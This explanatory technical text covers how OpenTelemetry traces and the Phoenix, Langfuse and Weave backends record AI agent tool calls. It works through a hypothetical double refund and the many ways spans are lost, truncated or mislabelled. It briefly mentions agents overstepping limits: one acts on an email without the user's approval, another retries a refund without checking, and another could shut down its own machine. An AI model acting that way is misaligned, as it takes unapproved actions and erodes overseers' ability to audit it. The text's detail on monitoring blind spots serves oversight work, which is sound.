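The second option is to record the text as attributes on the spans, which lets anyone who can read the traces read the conversations too. OpenTelemetry considers this best where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or the storage complies with them, for example in a system that is not yet in production. In many instrumentation libraries, the environment variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` controls this.

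The volume grows faster than one might expect, because the input to each model call includes the conversation so far. If every step adds *m* tokens to the conversation and the run has *n* model calls, the inputs recorded on the spans come to about

m + 2m + ... + nm = m · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 100 calls and 1,000 tokens per step, the final transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the trace contains about 5 million. A backend may refuse or cut off attributes of that size.

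This repetition is useful to an investigator, though, because each span has a copy of what the model received at that moment, in the original order. If the harness later compacts the conversation, the earlier spans still contain the full text. In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues, such a trace would have preserved the user's instruction to wait for approval.

The arguments can also appear both in the model's output, as the model requested them, and on the `execute_tool` span, as the harness passed them to the function. If the two versions differ, something changed the arguments between the request and the execution. A transcript alone would contain only the version the model requested.

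The third pattern keeps the text in separate storage and puts a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with sensitive data or a high volume of traces, because the text can then have its own access controls. Greptime, which sells a database that can serve as the storage, claims that most teams end up using this pattern in production, but it gives no figures.

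To support the third pattern, instrumentation can provide a *hook*, a place where developers insert their own code to upload the text. The instrumentation should call the hook even for traces that sampling will discard, so the text of a conversation may be kept even if its spans are not. The hook can also modify the messages, for example to mask names. If the spans also contain text, the instrumentation should record the modified version. That text may differ from what the model received, so an investigator should find out what the hook does before quoting the text.

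The conventions defined no common way to write the reference and included only a note that someone still had to document one. Each application has to choose its own, so an investigator needs to know which one it chose and have access to the second store. That store may delete its contents before the backend deletes the spans.

### Tools behind the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets a harness call tools in a separate program, the *MCP server*. The refund function could be one of these tools. Unless the harness and the server share trace context, they produce separate traces with nothing to connect them.

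The `traceparent` header solves this for messages that travel over HTTP. But a harness can also start an MCP server on its own machine and exchange messages through the server's standard input and output, where there are no headers. MCP clients therefore put the trace context in the message's `_meta` field. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, notes that this works for both kinds of connection.

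A Model Context Protocol proposal, now final, documents this practice, which some of the project's libraries already followed. Keys in `_meta` normally need a prefix based on a domain name. The proposal exempts `traceparent` and two related W3C keys: `tracestate`, which holds data specific to a monitoring vendor, and `baggage`, which holds any values a developer wants to pass along. Without the exemption, one library might write `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` while another looked for `traceparent`, and the trace would break between them.

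OpenTelemetry has conventions for both the client's and the server's spans in an MCP tool call. Each span's name combines the MCP method and the tool, as in `tools/call issue_refund`. Its operation name is `execute_tool`, so a search for tool executions also finds it. It can also have attributes for the MCP session, the protocol version and the request's number within the connection. The client's span covers the wait for a response, and the server's span, nested beneath it, covers the time spent handling the request.

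If a harness already traces its tools, adding MCP instrumentation could make it record the same call twice on its own side, once as `execute_tool` and once as `tools/call`. Under the conventions, the MCP instrumentation should add its attributes to the existing span instead of creating a second one if it can reliably detect that other instrumentation is already tracing the execution. The rule is sensible, but it depends on libraries from different developers detecting each other.

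If they fail to, each refund leaves three spans: the harness's `execute_tool`, the MCP client's `tools/call` and the MCP server's `tools/call`. The double refund would then leave six, and someone who counted spans with "refund" in the name could report six refunds. Counting distinct call identifiers is safer. Searching by name can also miss spans, because libraries don't all follow the convention. Kludex's proposal gives the client and server spans names that begin "MCP send tools/call" and "MCP handle tools/call", so a search for the exact conventional name would miss both.

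### The double refund as a span tree

In this example, the harness runs the refund function itself, follows the conventions and leaves content capture off. The tree below shows only the first four digits of each span identifier.

```
Trace 7c1e5a90d2b84f36a1c05e9b3d7f2648

3f9a  invoke_agent refund-support      10:00:00.0 to 10:00:36.9   Unset
 ├─ 61c2  chat example-model           10:00:00.1 to 10:00:01.9   Unset
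 │        finish reason: tool_calls
 ├─ b07e  execute_tool issue_refund    10:00:02.0 to 10:00:32.0   Error
 │        call id: call_1   error.type: timeout
 ├─ 8d15  chat example-model           10:00:32.1 to 10:00:33.8   Unset
 │        finish reason: tool_calls
 ├─ e4a8  execute_tool issue_refund    10:00:33.9 to 10:00:35.1   Unset
 │        call id: call_2
 └─ 29bf  chat example-model           10:00:35.2 to 10:00:36.8   Unset
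          finish reason: stop
```

The trace records two runs of the refund function, while the visible conversation mentioned one refund. The first run lasted exactly 30 seconds, which suggests that the harness stopped waiting at a 30-second limit. The model requested the second call less than two seconds after it received the timeout. No other tool ran in between, so the agent didn't look up the order before it retried.

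The trace doesn't show what the two calls were for, so they could have been refunds of different amounts or for different orders. It also omits the agent's message to the customer. The transcript contains more on these points, but the times in the trace are what someone needs to find the matching entries in the payment ledger.

With content capture on, the two tool spans gain the following:

```
b07e  execute_tool issue_refund    Error, timeout
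      arguments: {"order": 1042, "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}

e4a8  execute_tool issue_refund    Unset
      arguments: {"order": 1042, "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}
      result:    {"status": "refunded", "amount": 40}
```

The matching arguments make a retry by far the most likely explanation. The last model call, `29bf`, now also contains the agent's statement that it made one refund. The trace now has the same information as the transcript, plus times, but neither can show whether the customer received 40 or 80 euros.

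That changes if the payment service reads the `traceparent` header and sends its spans to the same backend:

```
b07e  execute_tool issue_refund          10:00:02.0 to 10:00:32.0   Error
 └─ 5c70  POST /refunds                  10:00:02.1 to 10:00:32.6   Unset
          response code: 200

e4a8  execute_tool issue_refund          10:00:33.9 to 10:00:35.1   Unset
 └─ 9ae3  POST /refunds                  10:00:34.0 to 10:00:35.0   Unset
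          response code: 200
```

The first request succeeded at the payment service 0.6 seconds after the harness stopped waiting. OpenTelemetry allows a child span to end later than its parent, as it does here, and this is a good sign that the caller stopped waiting before the service finished. A difference between the two machines' clocks could also explain a gap this small, so the response code is better evidence than the times. The span status alone isn't enough either, because OpenTelemetry's HTTP conventions leave a server span's status Unset even when the server rejects a request as invalid. A refused refund and a completed one can therefore have the same status.

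Two successful responses are strong evidence of two payments, but they show only how the payment service's web software answered, and the ledger remains the record of what the service paid. The service might have recognised the second request as a duplicate and answered 200 without paying again.

### Versions and status

OpenTelemetry formed a group to write the generative-AI conventions in April 2024, at first only for calls to models. Greptime lists what later versions changed:

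| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for recording messages; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions and details of tool calls; an event for the results of quality evaluations |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Spans for retrieving documents; counts of tokens stored in and read from a cache |
| 1.41 | Tool name required in the name of an `execute_tool` span; separate client and internal forms of `invoke_agent`; spans for predefined workflows; counts of reasoning tokens |

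Before version 1.37, instrumentation recorded every message as a separate event. Long conversations produced so many events that developers had trouble searching and matching them up. Version 1.37 moved the messages into three attributes, for the instructions, the input and the output, which instrumentation can put on the span or on a single separate event.

In mid-2026 the conventions moved from OpenTelemetry's main collection to a new repository. A copy of the repository's README shows that the project created it on 5 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026), and the old pages now contain only a notice of the move. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, dates the move itself to June and explains that it lets the AI conventions be revised and released on their own schedule. Old copies are still in circulation, so the new repository is the place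 to check the conventions' status. Wang reports that the repository marks them as Development, meaning they may still change, and that it had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

An investigator has to read old spans as they are, and different parts of one system may follow different versions of OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions. Under the transition rules, instrumentation that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep using that version by default. Users get the newer format only if they set the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Greptime calls building on the conventions a reasonable bet, because the main concepts have settled even if the names may change. That is fair advice for a developer, who can update a dashboard when a name changes.

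A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would therefore miss spans from a service that still uses `gen_ai.system`, even if both services took part in the same refund. OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation attach its name, its version and the URL of the schema it follows to the spans it produces. If these are present, an investigator can use them to work out which attribute names to search for before concluding that a call never happened.

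## How actions go missing from a trace

In the span tree of the double refund, we assumed that every span reached the backend. In practice, spans often go missing, and a missing span usually looks the same as an operation that never happened. An investigator who finds no refund span has to know how the system was configured before concluding that no refund happened.

### Sampling

Sampling means keeping some traces and discarding the rest, mostly to save money. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the libraries that produce spans, sets the default to keeping everything, so somebody has to choose to sample. OpenTelemetry's guide *Sampling* suggests considering it at 1,000 or more traces per second, and says that 1% of the traces from a busy system can often represent the other 99% very accurately. That sample is useful for estimating averages, such as how often the refund tool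 times out, but it can't show what happened to order 1042 unless that order's trace was kept.

When a trace begins, *head sampling* decides whether to keep it, usually from the trace identifier and a fixed percentage. This is simple and takes little computation, but the decision comes before anyone knows whether the run will go wrong. A sampler that keeps 10% of all traces will therefore keep about 10% of the traces that contain a double refund.

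The odds get worse if an incident extends over several traces, for example because the harness starts a new trace for each message from the user. If the sampler keeps each trace independently with probability *p*, then for an incident with *n* traces

P(all survive) = pⁿ  and  P(none survive) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a conversation spans five traces and a sampler keeps 1 trace in 10, all five survive 1 time in 100,000, and none survive 59% of the time. In most of the remaining cases exactly one survives, and it may show the agent restoring a file but not deleting it. A custom sampler could keep or discard whole conversations, but OpenTelemetry doesn't include the conversation identifier among the attributes that instrumentation should supply at the start of a span for sampling decisions.

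A harness can also lose traces because of another program's settings. OpenTelemetry's default sampler follows the caller's decision about whether to record a trace, which arrives in the flags of the `traceparent` header. *Sampling Strategies*, in the documentation for the open-source search and monitoring system OpenSearch, recommends this because it prevents traces that only some of the services recorded. But if a company's website starts the agent runs and discards 99% of its traces, the harness will discard the same 99%, even if its own sampler is set to keep everything.

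*Tail sampling* postpones the decision whether to keep a trace until most of its spans have arrived, so it can keep every trace that contains an error. The OpenTelemetry collector's component for this waits 30 seconds by default (pkg.go.dev's *tailsamplingprocessor*, 2026), starting at the trace's first span (Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*). Many agent runs last longer. The refund run took 36.9 seconds, and the failed call's span ended 32 seconds in. If the first model call's span reached the collector without delay, the wait would end just before the error arrived, and a rule that keeps only traces with errors would discard this one.

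A longer wait needs more memory, because the collector holds every undecided trace. By default it holds up to 50,000. The monitoring company SigNoz warns that beyond that, the collector discards the oldest traces without evaluating them. Operators can also set a maximum trace size, and the collector immediately drops any trace that exceeds it. Long agent runs with content capture produce some of the largest traces, so they are the most likely to exceed this limit.

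Errors are also a poor guide to which agent runs matter, because a refund to the wrong customer can succeed without one. The tail sampler can match on attributes instead, so a rule could keep every trace with a call to `issue_refund`. *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, from the open-source machine-learning project MLflow, recommends the simpler approach of keeping every language-model and agent call.

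### Spans that never leave the program

Even with sampling off, a span still has to leave the program that created it, and OpenTelemetry exports a span only after it has ended. Under the specification's defaults, the usual processor queues up to 2,048 finished spans and sends them in batches of up to 512, either when a batch is full or after 5 seconds.

Suppose the harness crashes at 10:00:20, while it is waiting for the first refund. The first model call ended 18 seconds earlier, so the harness has probably exported its span. The spans for the refund and for the whole run are still open, so they are never exported. The payment service is unaffected by the crash and pays the customer at 10:00:32.6. The backend then has a span for one model call, with the finish reason `tool_calls` and a parent span that the backend never received, but it has no span for the refund. A crash always loses the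 spans of whatever was running at the time, which is usually what an investigator wants to see. The same would happen if the agent ran a command that shut down its own machine.

Spans can be lost without a crash if the queue fills up. If a program runs many agents that together produce 200 spans per second and the backend stops responding, the queue fills in about ten seconds. The processor then drops every new span until there is room. An export can take 30 seconds to time out. The exporter may retry, but if the export fails, the specification requires the program to discard the batch. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* recommends a queue of 4,096 to 8,192 spans in production, which would fill in 20 to 40 seconds at this rate.

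The agent keeps working when its spans are lost. In a proposal to add audit logging to OpenTelemetry, mlenkeit (2024) quotes the contributor Ted Young: "As a rule, the OpenTelemetry API never throws an exception." A monitoring fault shouldn't bring down the program being monitored, so the harness gets no error when a span disappears. Under OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.4.0*, a client that can't deliver its data should record the failure. That record is probably in the program's own log, so an investigator should look there as well.

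### Actions without a span of their own

A single tool call can perform many actions that the trace doesn't record separately. Suppose an agent writes a script that refunds 100 orders and runs it with a shell tool. If the script has no tracing code, the trace contains only one `execute_tool` span for the shell command. With content capture on, the span's recorded arguments might be `python refunds.py`. An earlier call that wrote the file may contain the script's text, but that text won't identify the orders if the script fetched them from a database. The harness can pass the trace identifier to the script in an environment variable, but the script would still need code to read it and produce spans, and an agent writing a quick script has little reason to add that code.

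A shell command can also start a background process and return immediately. The span then closes, apparently successful, while the process may run for hours. Nobody can add the outcome to that span later, because OpenTelemetry doesn't allow changes to a span that has ended.

Tools that run on a model provider's servers may leave no span of their own in the developer's trace. A web search, for example, can start and finish within a single model call, so the harness's instrumentation records only that call. Uninstrumented code does not appear in the trace.

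Sometimes a trace records an action but gives the wrong agent name or none at all. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, groups spans by agent name and shows those without one as "Unknown". If a subagent inherits the name of the agent that called it, a reader can't distinguish their tool calls by name. Honeycomb notes that the coding agent Claude Code doesn't set agent names in its telemetry, and that its span names begin with `claude_code` instead of following the conventions. Honeycomb's documentation includes a collector configuration that fills in the missing names.

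### Truncated values

OpenTelemetry's conventions let instrumentation shorten individual messages while keeping the JSON around them valid, so a shortened message is easy to mistake for a complete one. If an agent requests refunds for 200 orders in one message and the instrumentation cuts it after the first 50, the record still looks well formed. Shortening a long shell command can likewise hide a command that deletes files after several harmless ones. Backends may also cut off long values.

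By default, OpenTelemetry also limits each span to 128 events and 128 links. It requires that exporters have access to counts of dropped attributes, events and links, so a backend can show that something is missing. Those counts cover whole items, so they may not reveal a truncated value.

### Clocks and broken links

Two machines' clocks rarely agree exactly. In the refund example, the payment service finished the first payment at 10:00:32.6, 0.6 seconds after the harness stopped waiting. If the service's clock were one second behind, the same payment would appear to finish at 10:00:31.6. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the harness ignored an answer that arrived in time.

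A completed call between the two machines puts limits on the error. Let *θ* be the service's clock minus the harness's clock. The harness records the call from *c₁* to *c₂*, and the service records its part from *s₁* to *s₂*. The service can't start before the harness sends the request, and it normally finishes before the harness has the reply, so

s₂ − c₂ ≤ θ ≤ s₁ − c₁

The second refund ran from 33.9 to 35.1 seconds past the minute on the harness's clock, and from 34.0 to 35.0 on the service's. These times put *θ* between −0.1 and +0.1 seconds. Unless a clock jumped between the two refunds, the first payment finished 0.5 to 0.7 seconds after the timeout. The first refund alone can't give a lower bound on *θ*, because the harness never received its reply.

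Missing spans can also break the tree. The payment service's first span, `5c70`, lists `b07e` as its parent, so if `b07e` never arrives, an investigator can tell that a span is missing and what its identifier was. A lost span without children can't be detected this way. If a proxy between the two programs strips the `traceparent` header, every span may still arrive, but the payment service's spans will be in a separate trace.

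Sampling can also break the tree. OpenTelemetry never specified the exact algorithm of its older percentage sampler, so two versions of the library can make different decisions about the same trace identifier. OpenTelemetry recommends using that sampler only at the root of a trace and having later spans follow the root's decision.

### Who authorised the action

Even a trace with no missing spans contains little information about who authorized an action, because OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions have no attribute for the user, credentials or approval behind a tool call, or for whether a policy permitted it. The AI company TinyFish argues that OpenTelemetry wrote the conventions for developers looking for bugs, who can use the agent's identifier, name and version to trace a fault to a particular build. Another company, Kovrr, adds that a span doesn't show whether the user behind the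 agent had a right to the data.

Developers can record approvals in a custom span attribute, but it has to identify the approved call. Suppose refunds above 30 euros need a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor approves one refund of 40 euros on order 1042, which the agent issues as `call_1`. If the agent then issues a second refund as `call_2` and the harness marks both spans `approved: true`, the trace looks compliant. Recording that the approval was for `call_1` would show that nobody had approved `call_2`.

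The most detailed proposal for closing the gap is Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*. It covers gateways in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. A gateway is a program that sits between agents and their tools. Each request would carry an identifier for the user who delegated authority. The gateway would record whether it allowed or denied the call, in a span that names the rule responsible. If no rule allowed the call, the gateway would record `default-deny` in the span, so that the refusal doesn't look like an unexplained error.

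In the proposal's example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data and the gateway refuses with HTTP 403, but the agent-side span still has the status OK. Someone with only that half of the trace could conclude that the data had been deleted. The scheme also depends on the user identifier being accurate. Any program that handles the request could change the identifier, so it is useful as a label but doesn't prove who gave permission.

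Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In *Proposal*, GitHub user slovingu8688-beep asks for a standard event for an action that a system considered and deliberately did not carry out, so that a trace could record blocked refunds. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, requests a session on the subject and lists OpenTelemetry as a possible implementer. In *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) drafts a separate audit format meant to give verifiable evidence that agent sessions followed their declared intent and the rules for escalating to a human.

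The proposal by mlenkeit concerns delivery more than authority. mlenkeit argues that audit log providers must guarantee complete logs, which ordinary telemetry doesn't. In October 2025, OpenTelemetry's governance committee agreed that audit logging was within the project's scope but declined to form a group for it because it wanted to finish existing work first. It suggested that the proposers continue on their own. Falkenberg (2026), a developer at SAP, has since built a prototype that gives audit records their own interface in OpenTelemetry's Java library.

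The defence of the conventions is that OpenTelemetry designed tracing for debugging, where partial data is acceptable. A developer can discard nine traces in ten and still find out why a service is slow, and dropping a few spans is better than delaying a customer's order. Kovrr, though a critic, accepts part of this defence, because a standard field for "complied with policy" would need a standard policy, and every organisation has its own. A field for who approved a call doesn't have that problem, since it would mean the same thing under any policy. The defence is a good one for OpenTelemetry, but it is little help to a company that has no other record of what its agents did.

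### Settings for a trace that someone will review

A company can close many of these gaps if it is willing to pay for it.

| Setting | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record every agent run, even if the caller discards its own trace | Runs that a sampler would lose | Storage; some traces lack their first spans |
| Export each span as soon as it ends | Finished spans that a crash would destroy | More network requests |
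| Write a record before each important call starts | Calls in progress during a crash | More records to match up |
| Enlarge the queue, or make the program wait when it is full | Spans from bursts and short outages | Memory, or a stalled agent |
| Keep the collector's queue on disk | Spans that arrive while the backend is down | Disk space; possible duplicates |
| Capture arguments and results in full | Amounts, recipients and complete commands | Storage; sensitive data |
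| Instrument scripts, or send their traffic through a gateway | Actions behind a single tool call | Engineering time |
| Record the user, the credentials and the approval with each call identifier | Authority | Attribute names that outsiders must learn |
| Synchronise clocks | A more reliable order of events across machines | Routine maintenance |

Some of these take one line of configuration. OpenTelemetry's default sampler has a separate setting for callers that discarded their traces, and changing it from "always off" to "always on" covers the first row if the harness otherwise keeps everything. In OpenTelemetry's Go library, the `BlockOnQueueFull` option in *batch_span_processor.go* makes the program wait instead of dropping spans. Recording a call when it starts takes a little more work. OpenTelemetry notifies processors when a span starts as well as when it ends, so a developer can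 write a processor that saves a line to disk at the start. In the crash described above, that line would have shown that the harness was about to issue a refund.

The number of spans is rarely the obstacle for a business like the one in the example. The double refund produced six spans, so 1,000 similar runs a day would produce about 6,000. Captured content takes far more space, and instrumenting every script an agent might write isn't realistic.

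None of these settings stops the agent from acting when its actions can't be recorded. For some tools, a company may want to require this, for example by allowing a refund only after a record of it is in safe storage. A reviewer of mlenkeit's proposal suggested that an audit interface might raise an error where ordinary telemetry would fail silently. The proposers had already left out such a change after Young said it would need a strong case. A developer who wants the rule has to build it into the harness, and the company has to accept that refunds will stop whenever logging fails.

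## How Phoenix, Langfuse and Weave store and show tool calls

Spans that aren't lost on the way are stored in a backend. An investigator then depends on how the backend arranges the data, what it displays first and who can delete it. Phoenix comes from Arize, a company that makes monitoring software for AI. Langfuse is an open-source platform that the database company ClickHouse bought in January 2026. Weave belongs to Weights & Biases (W&B), which is better known for software that tracks the training of machine-learning models. All three accept OpenTelemetry spans, but they name tool calls differently, and a reviewer investigating the double refund would see something different first in each.

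### Phoenix and OpenInference

Phoenix uses a vocabulary called OpenInference. An OpenInference span is an ordinary OpenTelemetry span with extra attributes, the most important of which is `openinference.span.kind`. It is separate from OpenTelemetry's own span kinds (client, server, internal) and describes what sort of AI operation took place. Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds* lists eleven values:

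- `LLM`: a call to a language model
- `TOOL`: a call to an outside tool, API or function on a model's behalf
- `AGENT`: a wrapper around an agent's model calls and tool calls
- `CHAIN`: a starting point, or a link between steps
- `RETRIEVER`: a search for documents in a data store
- `EMBEDDING`: the conversion of text or other data into a vector
- `RERANKER`: the reordering of documents by relevance
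- `GUARDRAIL`: a check of a model's input or output against safety rules or a policy
- `EVALUATOR`: an evaluation
- `PROMPT`: the construction of a prompt
- `UNKNOWN`: the default when nobody has set a kind

Developers can use a `GUARDRAIL` span as a standard way to record a policy check. In the scenario from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocked an agent's first email. A `GUARDRAIL` span could have preserved that blocked attempt if a developer had created one.

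A `TOOL` span has five attributes of its own, in addition to those that any OpenInference span can have. The first refund call might look like this:

```
openinference.span.kind   TOOL
tool.id                   call_1
tool.name                 issue_refund
tool.description          Refund a customer's order
tool.parameters           {"order": 1042, "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}
tool.json_schema          (the arguments that issue_refund accepts)
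session.id                (the conversation)
user.id                   (the customer)
```

The tool's result goes into `output.value`, which every kind of span can use. The schema shows what the model was able to ask for. If `issue_refund` has no parameter for a reference number that would let the payment service recognise a repeated request, the agent couldn't have supplied one when it retried. `user.id` identifies the user the request belongs to, not the account whose credentials the tool used or the supervisor who approved the refund.

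Automatic instrumentation for OpenAI's Python library produces the `LLM` spans but not the `TOOL` spans, so Arize tells developers to wrap functions such as `issue_refund` themselves. Without those wrappers, a reader could still recover most of what happened from the chat history sent with the third model call, which contains both requests and both results. The times would be only approximate, because the first refund call could have run at any point between the end of the first model call at 10:00:01.9 and the start of the second at 10:00:32.1.

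Arize offers two ways to write the missing span. Its *Using Tracing Helpers* explains that a decorator, a line of code above a function's definition, turns every run of that function into a span and fills in the input, output and status automatically. A developer who wants to trace only part of a function can instead open a span around those lines and set the three values by hand. The decorator gives better evidence because it copies what the function actually received. With a hand-written span, a harness could record an amount of 40 and then pass 400 to the payment service.

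The decorator also records content by default, unlike instrumentation that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions. Developers can mask the text before it leaves the program, for example by setting the environment variables `OPENINFERENCE_HIDE_INPUTS` and `OPENINFERENCE_HIDE_OUTPUTS`.

The automatic status is less reliable than the automatic input because many tools catch their own errors and return them as text for the model to read. If `issue_refund` did this with the timeout, it would return normally, and the decorator would probably mark the span as a success even though its output contained the word "timeout". A reviewer should therefore also read the outputs of calls marked as successful.

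Developers can also have a coding agent add the instrumentation. Arize's `px setup` command delegates this to an agent such as Claude Code or Codex and waits until a real trace arrives. That trace confirms that the connection works, but someone still has to check that every important tool has a span.

In Phoenix, a reviewer who opens the trace of the double refund would see a tree like this, with an icon for each kind of span:

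```
AGENT   refund-support     36.9 s
 ├─ LLM    example-model    1.8 s
 ├─ TOOL   issue_refund    30.0 s   error
 ├─ LLM    example-model    1.7 s
 ├─ TOOL   issue_refund     1.2 s
 └─ LLM    example-model    1.6 s
```

The reviewer would probably start with the list of traces, which is less helpful. Phoenix fills its input and output columns from the root span, so someone skimming the list sees only the visible conversation, normally the customer's request and the agent's claim that it made one refund. If the root span has no input or output, the columns stay blank even when the spans beneath it have both.

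Developers often run Phoenix on their own machines, where a single command starts it. By default it stores its data in a SQLite database, an ordinary file on disk, but larger installations can use PostgreSQL. Authentication is optional, and without it, anyone who can open the interface can presumably read and delete traces.

### Langfuse and its single table

Langfuse calls a single operation an *observation*. Model calls, tool calls and agent steps are all observations. Observations from the same run share a trace identifier. The span for the first refund becomes an observation named `execute_tool issue_refund`.

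Langfuse used to update observations after they had arrived. Langfuse (2026) explains that calls to language models were slow and users wanted to see a trace while it was still running, so Langfuse's libraries sent one event when a call began and another when the answer came back. After Langfuse moved its tracing data to ClickHouse in December 2024, the first refund call would have passed through it roughly as follows:

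1. At 10:00:02, the library sends the call's identifier and arguments, and the call appears in the interface.
2. At 10:00:32, the library sends a second event with the same identifier and the timeout error.
3. Langfuse stores each event as a file that contains only what changed. It then fetches all the files for that identifier and merges them into a complete row.
4. Langfuse inserts the new row into ClickHouse, next to the old one.
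5. ClickHouse removes the old row later, when it merges data in the background. Until then, every query has to work out which row is the latest.

The last step became too slow, because a query over billions of records had to confirm that no newer version of a row existed before it could return anything. Langfuse also kept observations in one table and facts about the whole trace, such as the user and the session, in another, so it had to combine the two to find out how much one user's model calls had cost. By the second half of 2025, large customers could view only a few days of data in their dashboards, and listing recent traces took seconds.

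Langfuse solved this by no longer updating stored observations. OpenTelemetry doesn't allow changes to a finished span, so queries on a table that holds only finished spans don't have to search for newer versions. Langfuse rebuilt its own libraries on OpenTelemetry during 2025, and by March 2026 about 60% of the observations on its cloud service arrived through its OpenTelemetry endpoint. It then moved to one wide, "(mostly) immutable" table, in which every observation has its own copy of the user, session and tags. Tables that had taken seconds to load now took tens of milliseconds.

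Langfuse made the change for speed, but it also makes the traces better evidence. Before, a program could replace the recorded arguments of a refund call by sending another event with the same identifier. The new table has no such way to overwrite a finished observation.

The updates did help preserve records of interrupted calls, though. In the old design, Langfuse received the first refund's arguments while the call was still running, so a record of the attempt would probably have survived if the harness had crashed at 10:00:20. A design that sends only finished spans would have no record of that call.

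Data from older versions of Langfuse's libraries reaches the new table more slowly. A job runs every 3 minutes, with a 5-minute delay, to copy trace details such as the user onto each observation. A refund made at 10:00 might not appear there until about 10:08, although the old tables show it immediately. Langfuse also doesn't update observations after processing them. If the harness identifies the customer only halfway through a run, the earlier observations may have no user, and a search for that customer would return only the later part of the run.

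Langfuse also keeps a second copy of the observations in a separate table, with long inputs, outputs and metadata cut short, because a single row could contain several megabytes of text and slow the listings. Lists and dashboards read the shortened copy, and Langfuse fetches the full record only when someone opens it. A short tool call, such as a 40-euro refund, is complete in both copies. But if a call contains 200 order numbers, the disputed order may come after the cut, so a reviewer needs to open the full record before concluding that it isn't there.

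The new interface starts from the table of observations instead of a list of traces. Langfuse's reasoning is that an agent's trace may contain thousands of operations and the interesting ones are rarely at the top. A reviewer can filter by name, type, user, session, latency or error status. Filtering by the refund tool's name would give something like this:

```
Name                        Start        Latency   Status   Trace
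execute_tool issue_refund   10:00:02.0   30.0 s    error    7c1e...
execute_tool issue_refund   10:00:33.9    1.2 s             7c1e...
```

When both rows are listed, their shared trace identifier makes the repetition easy to notice. But a reviewer looking for problems would more likely filter by error status, which returns only the first row. They would then have to open the whole trace, one click away, to find the second call. Programs that use the newer version of Langfuse's observations API must also specify a time range, so an investigator needs to know roughly when the refund happened.

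In March 2026 the new design was in beta on Langfuse's cloud service, and Langfuse planned to release it later as version 4 for self-hosted systems. Anyone investigating a self-hosted system needs to know which version it was running at the time of the incident, because version 3 still accepted updates to stored records.

### Weave's calls and agent spans

Weave has two ways of recording a tool call, each with its own screens. In the older one, a developer puts `@weave.op` above a function, which makes the function an *op* and each run of it a *call*. W&B's *Tracing Basics* shows how a program can also get the call object, for example to read its identifier and attach feedback to the call later.

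Weave keeps versions of an op's code, so an investigator can see which version of `issue_refund` ran on a given day, information that most transcripts lack. This covers only the developer's function, so a change at the payment service doesn't create a new version. W&B's *Op Delete* documents a request that deletes chosen versions of an op or all of them, so the history can also be lost.

The newer method is for agents, and W&B describes it as a public preview. W&B's *Trace your agents* divides an agent's activity into conversations, conversations into turns, turns into model calls, and model calls into tool calls. A turn is one user message and the agent's complete response to it. Tool calls are `execute_tool` spans with a name, arguments, a result and, optionally, the identifier from the model's request. Conversations have no span, so Weave groups their turns by a shared identifier. Each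 turn is a separate trace, so sampling can keep some turns of a conversation and drop others.

In W&B's examples, the tool call sits inside the model call that requested it, and the model call's span stays open while the tool runs. This would change the shape of the double refund:

```
invoke_agent refund-support             10:00:00.0 to 10:00:36.9
 ├─ chat example-model                  10:00:00.1 to 10:00:32.0
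 │   └─ execute_tool issue_refund       10:00:02.0 to 10:00:32.0   Error
 ├─ chat example-model                  10:00:32.1 to 10:00:35.1
 │   └─ execute_tool issue_refund       10:00:33.9 to 10:00:35.1
 └─ chat example-model                  10:00:35.2 to 10:00:36.8
```

The tree now shows which model call led to which refund. But the first model call seems to have taken 32 seconds, although the model answered in less than two. And if the harness crashed at 10:00:20, the model call's span would still be open and Weave would receive nothing from the run. With the original tree, Weave would probably have received at least that span.

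Weave's older calls have the same weakness. According to W&B, Weave's TypeScript library has a setting, on by default, that pairs each call's start and end inside the program and sends only finished calls. Both Langfuse and Weave have thus moved towards records that arrive complete or not at all. This suits a developer who wants fast, tidy tables, but it loses the calls that were in progress when something went badly wrong.

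Weave's agent tracing functions do nothing, and raise no error, if tracing is off or the program never called `weave.init()`. W&B presents this as a convenience, because developers can leave the tracing code in place and turn it on or off through configuration. But it also means an investigator can't take an empty project as proof that no agent ran.

A harness that already produces OpenTelemetry spans can send them to Weave without using Weave's library. According to W&B's *Send OpenTelemetry spans to the Agents view*, Weave drops spans that arrive without team and project names, and the Agents view recognises a tool call by a `gen_ai.operation.name` attribute set to `execute_tool`. Weave would store an OpenInference `TOOL` span without that attribute, but the Agents view wouldn't display it as a tool call.

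The older Traces view receives spans through a separate address, which accepts several vocabularies, including OpenInference and Langfuse's own attributes. W&B notes that the Chat view shows tool calls from these spans only as raw JSON. If two attributes in a span correspond to the same Weave field, Weave chooses between them by a fixed order of priority. If their values conflict, a reviewer can see both in the side panel that shows the full span.

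The Agents view is probably the easiest of the three interfaces for a reader who isn't a programmer. W&B's *View agent activity* describes a page for each conversation, on which every turn shows its duration and number of tool calls. The tool calls in the refund conversation would look roughly like this:

```
Turn 1                       2 tool calls    36.9 s

issue_refund   10:00:02.0    30.0 s    ERROR
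   Args      order 1042, amount 40, currency EUR

issue_refund   10:00:33.9     1.2 s
   Args      order 1042, amount 40, currency EUR
   Result    status refunded, amount 40
```

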